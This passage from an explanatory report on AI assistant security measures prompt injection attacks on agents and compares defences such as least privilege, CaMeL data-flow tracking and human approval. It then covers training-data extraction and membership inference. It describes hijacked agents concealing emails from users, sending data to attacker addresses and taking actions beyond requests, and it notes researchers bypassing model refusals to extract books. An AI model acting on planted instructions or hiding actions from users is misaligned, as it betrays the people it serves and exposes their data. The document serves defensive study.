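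The attacker has to guess what people will ask and needs access to the same embedding model, but neither is hard in the retailer's case. "How do I return a kettle?" is a safe guess, and many companies rent their embedding models from the same few vendors. If the attack arrives in an email that the assistant has to answer, the first factor is already 1 because the assistant must read the email.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

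The largest public measurement of the second factor comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or health care in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8.

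Each scenario gave the agent a harmless task and let the contestant fill in part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the contestant must use a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most scenarios had one automatic check for the harmful action and another that scored whether the agent's final answer gave the attack away. An attack that worked but left a clue for the user therefore usually counted as a failure.

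Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the capable ones.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Before writing their text, contestants could see the whole conversation and which tools the agent had used so far. They also knew exactly which action they had to trigger, down to details such as an email's identifier. A real attacker would have to find out or guess most of this. The text was also certain to reach the model, so contestants didn't have to get the agent to retrieve it.

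The bound has gaps, however. Contestants could not build up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, as a customer in a chat window can. The rates are also averages over contestants of very different skill, a few of whom accounted for a large share of the successes, so a skilled attacker will succeed more than 0.5% of the time. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

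Many attacks also worked on targets other than the one they were made for. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. According to CAISI, attacks that beat a robust model were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A retailer that picks a cheaper, weaker model for its assistant may therefore face attacks developed against a more robust one.

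### Newer models and repeated attempts

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which Schneier on Security quotes, come from a benchmark of attacks from the Arena. They give the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds. The last column below shows what the fifteen-attempt figure would be if the attempts were independent and each had the single-attempt chance of success.

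| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, reported | Fifteen attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Opus 5 the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference from 2.0%, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The figures probably differ because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI, which uses a version of the same benchmark, explains that its figures are averages across scenarios, and such averages grow more slowly when the scenarios vary in difficulty.

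The benchmark for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the technology site TechFeed. A hypothetical example comes close to the real figures. In this example, 27 scenarios resist every attack, and the other is breached by 5.6% of attempts. The average success rate for a single attempt across all 28 scenarios is then 0.2%. With fifteen attempts, the chance of breaching the weak scenario at least once is 58%, which raises the average across all 28 to 2.1%. The extra attempts on the other 27 scenarios add nothing to that average.

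The 2.0% figure is not a reliable forecast for a single retailer, whose one assistant, with one set of tools, could resemble the 27 or the 1. If it resembles the 1, an attacker who sends fifteen emails has a better than even chance of succeeding. The retailer can find out which it resembles only by testing its own system.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) also show a large improvement. On 1,810 attacks from the 2026 contests, an attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's test, which used a different set of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly, though the choice of attacks alone probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these numbers describe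 the state of the art in the summer.

The kind of work an agent does can matter more than the model's generation. VentureBeat reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

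### Is the problem nearly solved?

Optimists have a good case in web browsing. VentureBeat reports that professional attackers tried to hijack Opus 4.8 ten times in each of 129 browser environments, and that added safeguards cut their success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives rates of 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them, again across 129 scenarios. An attacker has to get past two layers of safeguards, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions.

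OpenAI has similar evidence of progress. In its internal tests, 96.23% of indirect injections failed against Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra. OpenAI also tested whether its agents would follow instructions they found on a simulated message board, such as instructions to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

Attackers move after defenders, so an adaptive attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until something gets through. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and co-authors (not the Gmail study) as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Defences for image classifiers were also reported to work and then broken by adaptive attacks.

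Some of the best recent figures are open to this objection. The attacks in OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark date from April 2026 or earlier and don't change in response to the model under test. OpenAI's internal figure has another weakness, because the company trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and then measured the improvement with GPT-Red's evaluations. On attacks from outside the company, Astra still failed within fifteen attempts in 8.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Arena at 0.5%, did much worse on a different Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts its failure rate there at 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

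The browser results are more reliable because the attackers in the Opus 4.8 tests adapted to the model as they went, and the test environments weren't used in its training. Even so, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The tests also covered only one kind of agent, protected by one company's software. VentureBeat points out that the safeguards behind the 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 come with Anthropic's own products, and that customers who connect to the model through its programming interface don't get them. A retailer that builds its own assistant would normally connect that way, so the higher figure is more relevant until the retailer adds its own safeguards.

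An adaptive attacker also faces limits, because someone who fills in an enquiry form cannot tell whether the agent read it, and a retailer can block an account after a few odd messages. However, the attacker can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise on that, as the thief did with a substitute for the fraud filter.

The difference between attack success rates of 0.2% and 3.1% per attempt matters to a company choosing a model today. If the benchmark averages apply, 2 of every 1,000 malicious emails would succeed instead of 31. But sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and if an assistant can open every customer's record, one successful attack may be enough to expose those records.

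## Limiting the damage a hijacked assistant can do

An attacker who hijacks an assistant can reach only the records the assistant's tools can open, and can send them only where the assistant can send messages. The company that builds the assistant controls both. Training a model to ignore misplaced commands, or filtering suspicious text out of its input, makes a hijack less likely. Restricting the assistant's data, tools and outgoing messages limits the damage if it is hijacked anyway.

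Testing a trained model or a filter gives an attack success rate, such as two per thousand attempts, that holds only for attacks like those in the test. A restriction in ordinary software can give a guarantee. If the assistant's account has no permission to read card numbers in the database, no email can make the assistant read them there. This protects the numbers only if an engineer set the permission correctly and nobody has typed a card number into a notes field. Neither condition depends on how cleverly an attacker writes, and the retailer can check both.

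In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade for a security filter, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that get through. That standard seems too strict where a successful attack costs the retailer only one small refund.

### Measured rates in business software

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models with 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, a user made an ordinary request while another model planted text in the material the agent would read. The attacking model had up to five attempts and got feedback after each failure. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a summary of a customer's account to the account owner. A planted line in the account notes says that summaries now go to a compliance address,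 and the agent sends the summary there.

Attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with the other six models in between. These figures are upper bounds because Dingeto and Leeney had screened the scenarios with Claude Haiku, and all eight models predate the summer's improvements. Two types of attack worked at most 2% of the time because the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description.

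Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, also tested their own filter, which checks each service's response before the agent reads it. On three models it cut the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points and wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of harmless responses. It relies partly on surface signs such as fake audit entries, which an attacker who knows about them can leave out. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the lowest possible attack success rate on four public benchmarks for a pair of filters between an agent and its tools, but this is also a measured rate rather than a guarantee.

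*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defences last. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and ran an automated attacker that sent prompts in rounds of ten, improving them after each round. Five defences that relied on a model's judgement, such as warnings in the system prompt or tags around the user's text, had a critical leak after 39 to 277 rounds. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any answer containing pieces of the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

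That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring counted a leak only if a secret or other text from the system prompt appeared word for word, which is also what the filter blocked. A secret spelled backwards could have passed the filter without being counted. The filter also wouldn't protect customer records. A customer who asks about her order needs to see the details, so the software has to check whose details they are before showing them.

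Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action the company's coding agent tries to take. An outside firm ran 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds. In a separate exercise using attacks designed to beat the classifier, it still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

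### Removing access and ways out

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. To answer the kettle email, the assistant needs one customer's orders, so its database tool should return only those. If the tool accepts any email address as a search term, a hijacked model can use it to look up every customer. The software can prevent this by filling in the customer's identity itself.

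An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant only if the assistant reads outside text, has access to private data and can send that data to the attacker. A company can prevent theft by removing any one of these. A chatbot that answers questions about kettle sizes doesn't need access to the customer database, and an agent that writes sales reports from the database may not need to read email. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders needs both outside text and private data, so the company has to remove any way for it to send data to an attacker.

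Removing links from answers is not enough to block unapproved outbound requests, since EchoLeak and SalesBleed both bypassed link filters. It is safer to allow outgoing connections only to a short list of destinations, check that none of them forwards requests, and stop the chat window from loading outside images. These measures don't prevent unjustified refunds, so ordinary code has to check refunds separately.

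### Design patterns for agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that some injections will succeed. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. It describes six design patterns for ensuring this, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

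| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Injected text can still change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split up by document |
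| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | The model that reads can still return false information |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Injected text can still alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the customer's exact words |

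Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accountants. A malicious file could make an ordinary agent open other files and send them to a stranger. With map-reduce, an attacker can only get the file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a fake invoice.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and tracks where every value came from, which is called data-flow tracking. Suppose an employee tells an internal assistant, "Send the supplier the fault report it asked for in its last email."

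The planning model receives only this sentence. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the supplier's address and the report's name, fetches the report and sends it to that address. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and does the extraction. Hidden text in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. A plain dual-LLM system would then send the report to the attacker.

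CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything derived from a tagged value inherits the tag, so the address stays marked as coming from an outside email. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. The policy might allow confidential reports to go only to addresses on the company's supplier list, with any other address blocked or referred to the employee.

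The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted it for systems in which one agent delegates to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark could not show whether CaMeL made it safer.

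The remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed text to another. The first agent treated a web page as untrusted data but pasted it into its instructions to the second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. A company that splits its assistant into several agents therefore needs to keep the tags that mark data as untrusted when one agent passes text to another.

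They set no security policies, so their figures measure only whether an attacker could change the agents' steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks when not under attack, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With policies, it blocked all 588 attacks but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model.

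The benchmark probably makes the policies look less worthwhile than they are. In two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the task's program would never call, so the fixed program was enough to stop it. Policies matter more when an attacker plants false data instead of a command. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of such attacks got past CaMeL's normal policies and none got past a stricter mode, though complete policies are hard to write for real systems.

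The tasks CaMeL can't do are often ones people want an agent for. "Read this letter and do what it asks" fails because the planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the letter. "Pay the attached bill" fails under a strict policy because the amount and account number come from an untrusted file. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from plans that could not adapt to what the agent read. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

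CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that its interpreter tracks every way one value can affect another, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. The interpreter updates a value's tag only when a line of the program runs. If a high bank balance makes the program skip a line, the value that line would have changed keeps its "public" tag, even though it now reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved that it has no such gaps, provided that developers label data sources correctly and check the tags at every sensitive tool. Some tasks require a program to treat an untrusted value as trusted, and the proof does not cover that decision.

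Attacks on the tested agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Data-flow tracking can show that an account number came from a file, but not whether the bill in that file is real.

### Whether human approval solves the problem

Asking a person to confirm each risky action requires little redesign of the system, and an attentive person would stop many attacks. But people who see many prompts stop reading them. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts.

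Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in that comparison, since it was about to make the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own projects. But other evidence points the same way. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

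Outside software development, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond their request. The figure is 32% without a phone call to the airport, which 88% approved and many people might welcome. Letting people set rules in advance did not help, because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved even more of these actions.

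A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

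In a study of 80 people, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps. When the screen also spelled out the combined effect of the steps, they approved 24.2%, but the drop from 32.5% could be chance. The median decision with this last screen took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an attacker could encode stolen data in characters that don't show on the screen, which even a careful reader would miss.

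Approval is therefore a weak main defence, but it can be useful for rare and important decisions. Users of Anthropic's tool reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to think when a decision is important enough. Who approves also matters, because a dishonest customer will confirm his own unjustified refund.

### The retailer's assistant, redesigned

CaMeL protects a trusted user from untrusted data, but a stranger who emails the retailer is both the user and the source of the data, so the retailer can't let the email determine the program. The retailer's developers have to write the steps for each kind of enquiry in advance, and the model only chooses among them and words the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend that a furniture retailer's chatbot have a fixed set of actions and access to only one customer's data per session.

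When the kettle email arrives, ordinary software looks for an account with the sender's address. Senders can forge addresses, so a match doesn't prove who wrote the email. The software therefore sends the answer to the address stored in the account and ignores any reply address in the email. If the email was forged, the forger receives nothing and the real customer gets a puzzling message about her own order.

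The database tool returns only that account's orders and has no search field. The document search covers product manuals and the returns policy but no longer includes old support tickets, which contain other people's details. The assistant starts each exchange without memory of other customers. It writes plain text, can link only to a fixed list of the retailer's pages, and can't add recipients. The network blocks all other outgoing connections.

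Even if an attacker controls the model completely, the model can read only one customer's data and general material in an exchange tied to her account, and whatever it writes goes only to her. It can't send her record to another customer or a stranger, as long as the software around the model works and nobody has taken over her mailbox. These limits don't keep her data from the vendor that hosts the model or the people who can read the logs.

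Refunds need their own limits. The model can propose one only by choosing an order from the customer's list. Code then checks that the order is eligible and hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is at most 50 euros. If so, it returns the money to the original payment method. A hijacked model could still trigger a refund for a kettle that isn't broken, so the retailer also caps refunds per account. Larger refunds go to an employee, who sees the order and all earlier refunds on one screen.

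The retailer loses some useful functions. The assistant can't send a receipt to a customer's accountant, help someone who writes from a new email address, or tell the recipient of a gift when it will arrive. It can't search past tickets to see how colleagues fixed the same fault, unless an employee has turned the answer into a help page. Staff who want a list of everyone who complained about the kettle need a separate tool that doesn't read incoming email. The customer who wants the replacement sent to her sister's address now has to log in and enter the address herself. The retailer can estimate how much it loses by counting last year's emails that asked for one of these functions.

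## What a model reveals about its training data

The redesigned assistant can look up only one customer's orders, but that limit applies only to the database. If the retailer has also fine-tuned its model on 100,000 past support exchanges, the model's parameters may hold some customers' details, and nobody can set access permissions on a parameter. Anyone who can use the model can try to extract those details. A leak from the document search or the logs is a different problem, because that data sits in ordinary files.

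### Memorisation, extraction, membership inference and inversion

Suppose a model's training data includes an old exchange in which a customer's name, Marta Lindqvist, is followed by her mobile number. The model has memorised that line if its parameters encode something specific to it, so that the model gives the line a higher probability than it would have without training on it. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised text. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that extraction requires memorisation, but not all memorised text can be extracted.

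In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. This can do harm even if the attacker sees no new text. If the retailer fine-tuned a model only on complaints about burns, anyone who shows that Marta's message was in the training data learns that she complained about a burn.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer its inputs. With a face-recognition model, an attacker could keep adjusting an image until the model's score for "Marta" is high, and end up with a face that resembles hers but matches no photo in the training data. Inversion can also expose people whose records were not in the training data. If a model recommends drug doses based partly on a genetic trait, someone who knows a patient's dose and age may be able to work out the trait.

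A model can also produce correct information about Marta without having memorised it. If her employer gives everyone an email address of the form firstname.lastname, the model can work out hers from the pattern. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between inferring and memorising with fictional job applicants, each of whom had a number that followed from other details in the file by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised the numbers because it had no other way to reduce its training error.

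The model may instead give a number that isn't Marta's. Language models produce plausible text, and they can put an invented phone number or debt next to a real name. That may harm her, but it reveals nothing about the training data. A stored number, a lucky guess and an invention look the same, so an attacker needs a way to tell which outputs are real.

### When a string counts as extractable

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. The probability that it answers a prompt p with the string s, which consists of the tokens s₁ to sₖ, is the product

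q(s | p) = q(s₁ | p) × q(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × q(sₖ | p, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

The usual extraction test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. The other 50 count as extracted if the model reproduces them exactly when it generates the most likely token at each step. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough to make a coincidental match very unlikely.

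Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a stricter definition. They fix a method of prompting, a number of attempts n and an acceptable risk of failure, here called β. In the simplest case, with one prompt and repeated sampling, a string is extractably memorised if

q(s | p) > τ and 1 − (1 − q(s | p))ⁿ ≥ 1 − β.

Researchers set the threshold τ using similar text that the model can't have trained on, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended. They set it so that only a small, chosen share of that text would pass. The other condition is that an attacker could realistically obtain the string. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

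OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in that data. The false-positive rate, measured on later articles, was 1.84%, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts.

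Personal details are usually much shorter than 50 tokens, but length is only a stand-in for unpredictability. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a model that gives Marta's phone number correctly is probably not guessing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rank the real value among decoys of the same type, which suits phone numbers better than a minimum length does.

Names are easier to guess. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 hospital discharge summaries. They prompted it with passages that came just before a name and counted a hit if the answer contained any name from the records. The fine-tuned model produced 1,334 different names. The original model, which had never seen the records, produced 719, so the 1,334 names can't all be counted as leaks.

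### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021 Carlini and co-authors recovered hundreds of training passages, some rare and sensitive, word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and others extracted training data from ChatGPT by making it repeat one word until its output broke down into unrelated text. These attacks showed that prompts alone can extract training data, including contact details, but both models are now obsolete.

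In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a novel, asked it to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
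|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so Ahmed and colleagues had to bypass their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied directly. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The procedure failed on a novel from July 2025, which was too recent for any of the four models to have trained on.

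A famous novel is relatively easy to extract because the web holds many copies and quotations of it, and models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Larger models also generally reproduce more. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, a range that probably reflects different methods as well as different models. The book results are therefore strong evidence that commercial safeguards can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many private phone numbers a model would reveal.

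Fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised earlier. Cooper reports that Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Cooper disputes the claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts matches of only five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that may have given away the wording. Even the undisputed ChatGPT result matters to the retailer, because fine-tuning a rented model could weaken the safeguards that stop it from revealing the vendor's training data.

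### How well attackers can infer membership

A membership attack gives each record a score, often based on how well the model predicts it, and treats those that score above a threshold as members of the training data. Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

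AUC can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds no attacker would use. Suppose an attacker has a list of a million people, of whom 1,000 complained to the retailer about burns. An attack that finds 60% of the members and wrongly flags 40% of everyone else produces 600 correct names and 399,600 wrong ones, so it is useless. Another attack finds only 5% of the members but wrongly flags just 1 in 100,000 of the others, producing 50 correct names and about 10 wrong ones. Its AUC could be barely above 0.5, yet anyone on its list of 60 very probably complained about a burn. Researchers therefore look at the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when its false-positive rate is very low.

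Knolle and co-authors published an audit of medical imaging models in *Nature* in 2026. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that the attack used in the audit barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, and that those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

The choice of non-members can also distort the results. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles written before 1 January 2017 as members and articles written after 1 January 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that a method that did not use the model at all found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, beating every real attack on the benchmark. It succeeded because old and new articles differ in ways unrelated to training.

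Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this by splitting one collection of web text at random. Their attack, LiRA, compares the target with reference models, some trained with a given record and some without it. They trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for each main attack. After one pass over the training data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the target's size. In a separate test, ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797.

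An attacker could rarely do all this, so the results are roughly an upper limit for attacks that use fewer resources on models like these. They also show that an attack can identify training examples that are impractical to extract. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

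Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer an explanation for the weak results. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token if it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model of that size did. With so little capacity for each record, a model does better to learn what the records have in common than to memorize them individually.

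Morris and colleagues predicted how well a simple membership attack would work from a model's capacity and the size of its dataset. Against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack scored 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million examples and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million, where 0.5 is guessing. They expect such attacks to fail on current language models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. But the prediction is for a simple attack on an average record, so someone whose record is unusual can take little reassurance from it.

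They also found that models trained on large, carefully deduplicated datasets reproduced training text about as often as unseen text, and concluded that all the successful extractions in that setting came from general patterns. Cooper and colleagues argue that such results don't justify concluding that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. The "unseen" text may have had near-copies in the training data, and extraction that fails with one way of prompting may succeed with another. Both groups still accept that a match is weak evidence until it has been compared with results for text the model never saw.

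### Fine-tuning on customers' messages

The retailer's fine-tuning favours an attacker more than a vendor's main training run does, because the dataset is small, the model usually trains on it several times, and this training happens last. Hayes and colleagues found that examples from late in training were generally easier to identify.

Companies often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Even an adapter has enough capacity to memorize personal data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits of storage per adapter parameter on one model and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 5 million parameters could store about 300,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, or three for each of the retailer's 100,000 exchanges.

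Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays with real contact details, on fictional applicants' files and on clinical cases, changing one condition at a time. The models memorised more when the dataset was smaller, when the learning steps were larger and when training continued past the point of best performance on held-out text. Stopping at that point removed much, but not all, of the memorisation, and model size then had no consistent effect.

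Early stopping helps least when a few secrets are mixed into ordinary text, as they are in the retailer's support emails. Most of that text is about returns and deliveries, with an occasional phone number that can't be predicted from the rest of the email. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 examples with random answers among 2,000 ordinary ones. The model memorised those 20 answers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone. When it trained on them alone, there was nothing general to learn, so early stopping ended the training after one pass. In the mixture, performance on the ordinary examples kept improving, so training continued and repeatedly included the 20 random answers.

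The evidence on repetition is mixed. In the hospital records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when trained with learning steps ten times as large. Szep and colleagues also found less leakage from a smaller dataset of 2,553 pathology reports, which seems to contradict Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. However, the two hospital datasets also differed in task and number of names, so the experiments that changed only dataset size are better evidence of its effect.

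Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked a system similar to the retailer's assistant. They fine-tuned models to take bookings and summarise each customer's wishes in a structured record with fields such as name, time and phone number. Without knowing anything about a particular customer, they extracted individual values with up to 67% precision and complete records with up to 26%. When they supplied part of a record, precision rose to as much as 100% for individual values and over 70% for complete records.

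Those figures somewhat overstate the risk. Zhang and colleagues counted any match with the training data as memorised, even phrases such as "Spanish food" or "19:00" that an attacker could easily guess by chance. Their method also needed the model's probabilities for each word, which a chat window doesn't show, though an insider or a supplier might have them.

Customers' messages can leak even if the model is trained only on the staff's replies and the messages serve just as input. Zhang and colleagues assume that a model doesn't memorise such input, but Szep and colleagues tested this case and found some leakage, though exact extraction was rare. The retailer would do better to replace names, numbers and addresses with placeholders before training. The assistant gets current details from the order database, so it doesn't need to learn old ones.

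### Differential privacy

Placeholders protect only the details that somebody finds. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

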